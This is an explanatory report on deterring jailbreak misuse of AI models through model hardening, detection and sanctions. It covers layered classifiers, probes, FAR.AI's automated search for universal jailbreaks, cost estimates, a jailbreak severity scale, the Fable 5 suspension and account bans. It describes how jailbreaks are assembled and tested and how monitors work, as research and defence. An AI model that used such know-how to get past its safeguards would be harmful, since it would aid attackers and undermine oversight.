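# Deterring Jailbreak Misuse: Model Hardening, Detection and Sanctions

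## Jailbreak misuse and the two ways to discourage it

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train them to refuse certain requests, such as writing ransomware, and put other protections around the model. Many people who try to get around a refusal mean no harm, but some want help with a cyberattack, a fraud or a weapon.

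A company has two ways to discourage people who mean harm. It can harden the model, making the safeguards harder to break, so that an attempt will probably fail. Or it can try to catch misusers and sanction them with anything from a warning or an account ban to a lawsuit or prosecution.

### What a jailbreak unlocks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the protections around Claude Fable 5. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Anthropic also reviews past use for patterns of misuse. It deliberately sets the classifiers to block more than it thinks is dangerous, and calls the extra band a "safety margin". This causes more false positives, which are harmless requests that the classifiers block.

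Because of that margin, jailbreaks vary considerably in what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets through a request that was probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a procedure, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into a prompt that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give. Someone with a universal jailbreak therefore has to find it only once, while someone with a narrow one has to search again whenever the project needs a different kind of help.

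In a companion post, Anthropic proposed a draft scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, its breadth (how many tasks it works on), how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people can get hold of it. The first score measures uplift, the amount a model adds to what a misuser could do without it. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

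### Why jailbreaking and misuse are different things

Ordinary users try to get round refusals quite often. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least weekly. Of these, 231 had tried to make it produce something it had refused, which is about two in three of those who had ever met a refusal. They gave three motives in nearly equal numbers: entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits, and getting a particular piece of information. One respondent was writing a book and wanted a gory scene. Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of these attempts. However, they did not ask whether the attempts worked or what people wanted the information for, so the survey does not show how many of the 231 intended harm.

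Other people jailbreak models for a living, or to make a point. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that US government auditors covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026 and got usable information for planning an attack from each in under 12 hours. All four reacted during the tests by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the auditors got past this with common techniques. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after its launch in June 2026, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one.

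That same month, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. They were doing research, but the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user for almost three weeks. Anthropic said several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

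Models can also be misused without a jailbreak. Attackers and defenders need much of the same help, and a request to scan a program for flaws can look identical coming from either. Anthropic says the difference is context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Fable 5's classifiers allow many low-risk requests of this sort, including searches for flaws that other tools can already find. Hardening does little to stop an attacker who makes only allowed requests, since they have no safeguard to break, but a company that looks at the attacker's whole pattern of use has at least a chance of noticing the misuse.

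### Who the misusers are

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so the list shows the range of misusers but gives little indication of how common each kind is. Four kinds are enough for thinking about deterrence, though we mostly have to infer what each of them fears.

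Casual rule-breakers want something small, such as a laugh or an answer the chatbot won't give. Losing an account they use every day would probably matter more to them than getting the laugh or the answer. Effort also puts them off, except for those who enjoy working out the puzzle.

Clymer and colleagues focus on novices planning serious harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count only attempts that take more than two weeks. Novices rely heavily on the model because they lack expertise. A ban matters to them mainly because it delays them, and arrest matters more, at least to those who expect to survive the attempt.

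Profit-seeking criminals can weigh penalties against expected profit. A ban does little to deter them if a new account is cheap, and prosecution is a threat only where the police can reach them. State-backed groups have salaries, staff and a government that is unlikely to hand them over. They may dislike exposure, and losing access slows them down, but a criminal penalty in another country probably deters them very little. Commercial spyware vendors fall somewhere between these two groups.

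### Denial and punishment

The distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment comes from Cold War strategy. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder drew it in a 1959 paper and developed the theory in a book, *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961). Deterrence by denial persuades an opponent that an attack will fail. Deterrence by punishment persuades the opponent that retaliation would outweigh the gains of even a successful attack. For Snyder, denial relied mainly on troops who could hold territory, and punishment mainly on nuclear weapons. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, summarises the usual trade-off. Punishment does great damage but is less likely to be carried out, while denial is nearly certain to be carried out but does the attacker less damage.

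Hardening a model deters jailbreak misuse by denial, while bans and prosecutions deter it by punishment. The usual trade-off between certainty and severity applies here fairly well, since a classifier can check every request, while prosecution is rare but can ruin a person's life.

Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, claim two advantages for denial in military strategy that also apply here. Denial does not depend on identifying the attacker, which is often hard online. And if deterrence fails and the attack comes anyway, the defences are still in place, whereas a failed threat of punishment leaves the victim able only to punish the attacker.

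Snyder did not think anyone could draw an absolutely sharp line between the two, and they overlap in AI safeguards. A classifier that blocks a request can also log it, and the log can lead to a ban, which both punishes the user and removes their means of trying again. Clymer and colleagues treat bans as a form of delay. They say that when a company tests its safeguards, it should let testers keep their accounts and add time to their scores whenever it would have banned them. A separate test estimates how much time to add by measuring how hard it is to get past identity verification, the checks that tie a new account to a real person or organisation (also called know-your-customer or KYC checks).

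### Crime as a choice under risk

To compare the two approaches it helps to put them into one sum, and economics has had one for decades. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in some other activity. Offenders on this view have much the same motives as other people, with different costs and benefits. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

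EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where Y is the gain from the offence, in money and satisfaction, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the probability of conviction, and U turns money into utility. With probability p the offender is left with Y − f, and otherwise keeps all of Y. For a risk-neutral person, someone who cares only about the average outcome, U is a straight line and the formula shrinks to Y − pf.

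A jailbreaker's gain is itself uncertain. The attempt takes effort, c, whether or not it works, and brings a benefit, B, only with some probability of success, s. On average it is worth sB − c. Put that in place of Y, write F for the punishment and V for the value of the person's best alternative, and a misuser tries a model when

sB − c − pF > V

Here p is the certainty of a sanction, F is its severity to the person who receives it, and pF is the expected penalty. Hardening lowers s and raises c. Detection, bans and legal action raise p or F.

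The certainty of punishment is the product of several probabilities. *Deterrence* (Nagin) explains this for ordinary crime, where the police have to catch the offender, then a court has to convict, and so on. In a hypothetical example, if a company flags half of all misusers, confirms half of those flags, and enforces a sanction in 40% of the confirmed cases, p is only 0.1.

In the inequality, misusers also keep B when the company catches them. By contrast, in a formula by the political scientist Alexander George, which Yamashita quotes, the attacker gains only if no retaliation comes. Keeping B seems right for a jailbreak, because a ban does not take back the instructions that the model already gave.

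### A worked example

Suppose success is worth 1,000 to someone, in whatever unit, and the chance of success is 0.5. The effort costs 50, the chance of a sanction is 0.1, the sanction would cost 500, and the best alternative is worth 300. The attempt is worth 500 − 50 − 50 = 400, which beats 300, so the person tries. Changing one number at a time gives this:

| Change | sB | c | pF | Value of trying | Does the person try (V = 300)? |
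|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 50 | 50 | 400 | Yes |
| s falls to 0.3 | 300 | 50 | 50 | 200 | No |
| p rises to 0.4 | 500 | 50 | 200 | 250 | No |
| F rises to 2,000 | 500 | 50 | 200 | 250 | No |

Smaller changes would have been enough. The person stops trying once s drops to 0.4, p reaches 0.3, F reaches 1,500 or the effort triples to 150.

The numbers differ for other misusers. Someone who values success at 10,000, as a person set on serious harm might, would go ahead even if a sanction of 500 were certain. Hardening alone would stop that person only if it lowered s to 0.04. For a state-backed group whose government shields it, F may be close to zero, in which case raising p has almost no effect.

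None of these changes removes the alternative. When s falls to 0.3, the person in the example takes the option worth 300, and whether misuse falls overall depends on what that option is. The person might give up and do something lawful, or might turn to a rival chatbot or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run beyond the reach of the developer's monitoring and bans. If misuse moves elsewhere, which is called displacement, the company that drove it away may see only the fall in its own figures. Similarly, in the Amazon case, if weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, an attacker who wanted those particular ones lost little by being turned away from Fable 5.

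In the table, quadrupling p has the same effect as quadrupling F because we assume a risk-neutral person. A 40% chance of losing 500 and a 10% chance of losing 2,000 both mean an average loss of 200, but someone who dislikes risk will find the second worse, and someone who enjoys risk will find the first worse. Becker worked this out and noted that, in the model, offenders must like risk if they respond more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment, as judges commonly believed. Later research reviewed by Nagin also suggests that certainty deters more than severity, particularly the certainty of getting caught.

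The example also assumes that people know the true values of s, p and F. Becker did not require perfect knowledge, and few misusers can have much idea how often a company bans people, so they act on a guess. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review of research on the perceived risk of sanctions, concludes that the perceived certainty of punishment matters more than anything else in shaping behavior. A company could therefore raise the real p from 0.1 to 0.4 and deter nobody if its users still believed it was 0.1. A misuser who overestimates s will also try, but a hardened model will probably still refuse.

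## The case for hardening models

A refusal takes effect before anyone gets hurt, whereas a misuser who is banned or prosecuted keeps whatever the model has already provided. This difference may be modest for a small fraud, since a bank can sometimes recover the money. It matters far more for a biological weapon, which is where the case for hardening is strongest.

Hardening also works without identifying the user or taking them to court. A classifier can block a request for malware regardless of who sent it. It checks a new account's first request like any other, so the sender can't avoid it by opening another account.

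Hardening also works on people who don't fear penalties. For them F, the loss from a sanction, is close to zero, so a company can deter them only by lowering s, the chance of success, or raising c, the effort required. Hardening does both. Such people exist. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

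Hardening can also help catch attackers. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI safeguards, writes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others until they give up, find one weak enough to break, or attract the attention of security staff. Each failed attempt gives staff another chance to notice the attacker, so lowering s may also raise p, the certainty of a sanction.

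### How companies harden a model

The first layer is refusal training. *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's technical report (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), recommends two additions. One trains the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, so that a user cannot simply switch off the safety rules. The other, deliberative alignment, trains the model to reason explicitly about conflicting instructions before it acts.

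Classifiers are separate from the model, with one checking requests and another checking replies. To build one, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to block and which to allow. It then uses those rules to prepare training data, trains the classifier and tests whether people can get past it. When a classifier flags an exchange with Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic published an early version of the method, called Constitutional Classifiers, in February 2025 and deployed it with Claude Opus 4 that May. OpenAI added layered defences to ChatGPT Agent two months later.

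Two newer kinds of monitor look at what happens between the request and the reply. The first checks the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which the company can read even when the user cannot. This text may show that the model is about to comply with a harmful request before any of the answer appears. The second, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer, and raises a flag when the sum passes a threshold. Timm and colleagues think probes are often harder to get past than text filters because they use the model's internal representation of what it is producing. Probes still need calibration and testing.

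A company wants several layers of defense because each one misses some attacks. Suppose refusal training, an input classifier and an output classifier each let through one attack in ten. Only one attack in a thousand gets past all three if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten does if they all miss the same attacks. An extra layer adds most when it works differently from the others, so a probe of the model's internal activity probably adds more than a second text filter.

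The last part is patching, or fixing the safeguards when someone finds a jailbreak. Developers already block many of the exact jailbreaks that circulate online, so Timm and colleagues expected copied ones to work poorly and adapted most of those they used. The underlying idea often still works after the patch. Some developers fail to block even exact copies. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

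Patching also depends on hearing about jailbreaks early. Anthropic has opened a programme for outside researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, and admits that this loses it goodwill with customers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, finds the industry as a whole much less organised. He says only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report a jailbreak. Gleave knows people at many of the labs, yet even he finds that they dispute how serious a reported jailbreak is, choose their own timetable for fixing it and don't promise to act.

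### How hard models are to break

When ChatGPT first came out, a single jailbreak worked on almost any request, according to CNAS (2026), a US think tank. Since then, the best-defended models have become much harder to break. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its testers could still break every leading model in late 2025, but the time needed for some of them had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly any more resistant. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models (R² = 0.097), and Davies credits the improvement to engineering effort.

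The institute was also one of the groups that tried to jailbreak Fable 5 before its release in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the testing took thousands of hours in total and that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, compares four companies' models on the same test. Timm and colleagues collected 67 elements of known jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software that combines them into complete attacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 that an experienced tester chose by hand. The attacks were meant to get models to comply with 360 harmful requests, split evenly between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

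Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the testing had three rounds. Each combination was first tested on eight requests per domain and advanced if it worked on at least half. Those that passed were tested on 24 new requests with the same pass mark, and those that passed again were tested on the domain's full set of 72. A combination that worked on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

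| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Over three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, but none was universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted them all. Timm and colleagues point out that both companies had spent more than a year improving layered defences, and that other developers could copy most of this work from public descriptions. Gleave was "until recently fairly bearish" about such defences, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with him on The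 Cognitive Revolution podcast.

The weaker models' faults were also easy to find. The expert broke Grok and Gemini far more often than random search did, but mostly in the same domains. Across the ten pairs of model and domain, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. So a developer with a similar tool could have found most of these faults itself, for a few thousand dollars at most.

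Biology is a partial exception. FAR.AI's announcement claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. The previous version, Grok 4.3, had ten in biology when the expert chose the combinations. Grok 4.5 had none, although it did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. A company can apparently fix one domain within a single release if it wants to.

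However, the biology result may undercount universal jailbreaks. Automated graders decided whether each attack had worked, and when people checked a sample, they found that the graders had missed a third of the real successes in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The graders must have missed a smaller share for some jailbreaks, since they found ten for Grok 4.3, but they may have missed others. This matters less for the stronger models, because the human checkers found no successful jailbreaks in a random sample of 200 responses from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

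### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 and $278 are averages: what FAR.AI spent on running the random search, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who wants only one jailbreak and stops on finding it. Roughly, that cost is

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

with a correction for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. The answer depends heavily on how the attacker searches. One who tests each candidate on eight requests before testing it properly would pay between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. One who skips that quick check would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. These ranges leave out biology, where there was nothing to find. The order of the models stayed the same under every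 assumption they tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

The $14,000 for the two strongest models is instead an estimated lower bound. If n candidates all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in n would work, so an attacker drawing from the same pool would have to try at least about n/3 of them on average. Trying that many would cost roughly $14,000. The figure depends on how much FAR.AI tested. If it had tested twice as many candidates, still without success, the figure would have roughly doubled without any change in the models. Breaking Fable 5 might cost $15,000 or $15 million, or it might be impossible with these methods. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities or show which of the two models is stronger.

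The estimate is for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and it leaves out the attacker's time and any accounts banned during the search, so the real cost is probably higher for most attackers. However, Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adapt to a particular model's responses, which cost more to run but can work better against the strongest models. An attacker with a single question also does not need a universal jailbreak, and the figures do not cover narrow ones.

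The test also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Earlier research suggested that jailbreaking makes a model less capable, which would limit the damage, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models improve.

A cost of $58 is too low to be a deterrent. Clymer and colleagues imagine a novice with up to $30,000 to spend, who could afford even $14,000, and a state could afford that easily. If hardening stops such people, it is probably because a jailbreak takes time and skill and there is a real chance of never finding one.

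Gray Swan, a security company, publishes more recent test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, updated in December 2026. The tracker gives the chance that a single attempt gets harmful help from a model. For biological weapons, this was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, it was 1.4%, 2.3% and 5.7%. These rates can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's counts, because one successful attempt achieves far less than a universal jailbreak.

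Even when each attempt has a low chance of success, someone who can keep trying may well succeed. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach about 50% after 24 attempts at a 2.9% success rate, or after 11 at 6.2%. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failures and may also keep running into the same defence, but the arithmetic shows why hardening works much better when something such as an account ban limits the number of tries.

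### The cost of blocking too much

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a jailbreak test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. FAR.AI's leaderboard measures only whether models refuse harmful requests.

Over-blocking is hard to avoid because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless. A company can block fewer harmless requests by raising the classifier's threshold, but the classifier then misses more harmful ones.

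Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests for Fable 5 into four groups. It tries to block all requests in the first group, such as those for ransomware or the sabotage of power and water systems, which help attackers far more than defenders. The second group is routine professional work that looks just like an attack, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it. Anthropic blocks this too, and plans to keep doing so until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. The third group is lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems, which mostly gets through, although Anthropic still blocks a large share of it as part of the safety margin. The fourth is ordinary work such as debugging, where any block is a mistake.

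For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much wider than for any earlier model. It knew this would annoy people, but accepted the false positives so that it could release the model's other abilities. Some of the people blocked are defenders, so the false positives also do some harm to security. Anthropic argues that finding and responsibly disclosing software flaws helps defenders more than attackers.

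Biology had the widest margin. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic diverted almost every biology question to a weaker model, including questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic says it would otherwise have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months. On 7 August it released a new classifier, which reduced these diversions by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, describing the harmless uses in detail, and retrained it. Fable 5 still turned away questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it was of little use to professional biologists and drug developers in their work.

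FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July, when the broader classifier was still in place. A clean result in biology is easier to get when the model answers almost no biology questions, so the July result is weaker evidence about the version people have used since August.

Blocking harmless requests probably also creates more jailbreak attempts. Most people in Grosse and Ebert's survey who had had a request refused had tried to get around the refusal. If Fable users behave similarly, a wide safety margin gives many ordinary people a reason to try a jailbreak, and the company then has to tell them apart from the few who mean harm.

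### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Anthropic describes it as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The safeguards on Fable 5 were meant to keep those abilities from everyone else.

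When Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws, in one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from both models. Anthropic says that the order gave no details of the security concern and that the government had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that day but kept its other models available.

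Anthropic argued from the start that the finding was minor because the flaws were simple and already known. After two more weeks of testing, it named Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 as some of the weaker models that could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration.

Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The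 government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

Anthropic mainly argued against the withdrawal on the grounds that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, it would stop nearly all new releases. Every safeguard in the industry has such jailbreaks. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch the rest through monitoring. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law that set out a fair and transparent process for doing so.

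The government did not give its reasoning in the letter, so this account of its case is partly a reconstruction. Only the safeguards stood between the public and Mythos 5's abilities, and someone had got past one of them within three days of the launch. Nobody yet knew what else the same method might make the model produce, which may matter more than what it produced that time. A suspension is also reversible, unlike a successful attack on a power grid. And on 12 June the company that stood to lose most from a suspension was the main one calling the finding harmless.

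These arguments could justify a pause of a few days while government testers checked Anthropic's claim, but they do little to justify one of almost three weeks. Testers could easily check the claim by giving the same task to other models, and if it was right, the suspension kept little from an attacker. But nearly all the public evidence on this point comes from Anthropic, and the government may have known something it did not share.

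The new classifier was an odd way to harden the model, because Anthropic considered the behaviour in the Amazon report to be routine defensive work that Fable 5 had blocked only as a precaution. The classifier blocks this work more thoroughly, and as a result programmers who had nothing to do with the report get more false positives.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic's answer is its draft 0-to-4 scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. High and low scores on the four axes look like this:

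| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | It works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try, with little skill | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
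| Discoverability | It is already public or very easy to find | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret |

Capability gain, the first axis, depends on how much the output would help someone who already knows about hacking. Ease of weaponization, the third, depends on how skilled the person must be at prompting AI models. A jailbreak that needs a patient expert to operate could therefore still produce something very dangerous.

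Adding the scores gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. People applying the scale can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others. Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to cripple a power grid or banking system, as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

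The Amazon jailbreak would probably have scored at or near the bottom of this scale. If weaker models really could do everything it got Fable 5 to do, its capability gain was zero or close to it. If the government and Anthropic had had a scale like this in June, they could at least have argued about a question that both could test.

It would not have settled the government's broader worry about what else might get through, because CJS mainly scores what a jailbreak is known to unlock. CJS also measures capability gain against whatever is already available, so as weaker and less protected models improve, the same jailbreak of the same model gets a lower score, even though an attacker can do just as much damage with it. That is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since fixing one that adds nothing will not stop anyone, but it could be quite misleading as a measure of the danger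 to the public.

If each company scores jailbreaks of its own models, the disputes over severity that Gleave describes could become disputes over scores. Software security has had a common severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for about two decades, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks to it for lessons. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that it grades them on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's four axes.

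## The case for detecting misuse and banning accounts

Even well-defended models are sometimes jailbroken, but this usually takes many attempts. Each attempt passes through the developer's systems and can leave a trace, and the developer has to notice only one to catch the attacker.

Monitoring can also catch misuse that involves no jailbreak. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes two researchers who used Claude to design or redesign toxins in state-supported programmes. Claude's biology classifier let most of this work through, as Anthropic intended, because it looks for known biological weapons and the same research could produce painkillers. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in work this technical, so the company also needs evidence about the account and the institution behind it.

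### How repeated attempts add up

Let q be the chance that the company detects any one attempt. The attempt then goes unnoticed with probability 1 − q. If attempts are independent, n of them all go unnoticed with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of detecting at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose q is 2%. Someone who tries once will almost certainly go undetected. The chance of detection is 18% after 10 attempts, about 50% after 35, and 87% after 100. A detector that misses 49 attempts out of 50 can therefore catch most people who keep trying.

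An attacker may break the model before getting caught, so detection is in a race with success. Let a be the chance that one attempt works. If the company bans the attacker at the first detection, and success and detection are independent, the chance of a success before the ban is

a(1 − q) / (a + q − aq)

With a at 1% and q at 2%, this is about one in three. If hardening lowers a to 0.1%, it drops to about one in 20.

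Real attempts are not independent. A detector that misses one attempt will probably miss the next if the attacker uses the same method. Suppose half of all misusers use a method that the detector catches 4% of the time, and the other half use one that it never catches. The average is still 2%, but after 100 attempts each, the company has detected only 49% of misusers instead of 87%. Any such variation lowers the overall figure, because extra attempts by people the detector never catches add no detections.

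But q can also rise as an account's record grows, because staff who notice one suspicious request can go back through the rest of the account. Whether this happens depends on what the company does after the first flag.

### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company finds violations through its own detection systems and reports from users. Other cases begin with a tip from outside. According to Anthropic, a warning from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its platform led to the discovery of a political influence operation in Kenya.

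In a case from May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, to make it spread more easily and evade immunity. A company interested only in hardening could have stopped there, but the application named a military research institute, so Anthropic's investigators looked further.

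Investigators traced a single blocked request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' location, and its developers reached Claude through unofficial resellers and fake accounts. Anthropic banned all the accounts it could connect to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the platform's traffic, and told other AI companies and governments what it had found.

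Companies can also use sanctions milder than a ban. Anthropic (2026) lists warnings and suspensions as well as termination of access. According to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026), OpenAI may warn or temporarily suspend people who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material, and repeated violations can lead to permanent removal. A warning does little damage if the flag was a mistake, and it may be enough for a casual rule-breaker. But someone planning an attack would mostly learn from it that the company has noticed, which is useful to them.

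Anthropic next searches for linked accounts by checking metadata, the information about an account's connections and activity, for signs that several accounts use the same proxy service. It then tries to identify the organisation behind them so that it can act against all the accounts at once. It also builds detectors for an operation's habits, such as the format of its requests, to recognise the same people if they come back.

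However, an account may not reveal who is using it. Anthropic investigated one account over a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, and found that it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some misusers also steal the access keys that businesses use to connect their software to Claude. The records then identify the business instead of the thief, so a hasty ban would punish the business.

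All of this work depends on stored data. Anthropic keeps a 30-day record of Fable 5 use, so investigators can read earlier requests when something looks wrong. Some customers of AI services instead have "zero data retention", meaning the provider does not store their requests or the answers. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide what its users were asking. A classifier can still block a harmful request as it arrives, but without a record nobody can see what came before it.

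Stored data can reveal activity that no single request would. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of use linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. A 30-day window is short for a slow project. Someone who sends one revealing request a week leaves only four or five in that window, unless the company keeps flagged material for longer.

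### What misusers did before they lost access

Some of the operations in Anthropic's threat report had done a great deal of damage by the time the company stopped them, and others had barely started.

| Operation | What it had done |
|---|---|
| Thieves linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group | Took over a terabyte of data from one technology company, and data belonging to about 200 clients of another |
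| A lone French-speaking political hacker | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, including political organisations |
| A suspected Russian espionage group | Targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 national identity records from one agency |
| A Chinese dating-app studio | Used AI personas, presented as real people, to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| A French advertising agency running about 70 fake news sites | Published at least 8,913 articles, most of which got little attention |
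| A commercial surveillance vendor | Was still piloting a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf |

Detection seems to have worked best against the propaganda and surveillance projects, which take a long time to build. An AI company may see people planning an influence operation and writing the material, while a social network usually sees it only when the posts appear. Anthropic disrupted several of these operations before they found an audience.

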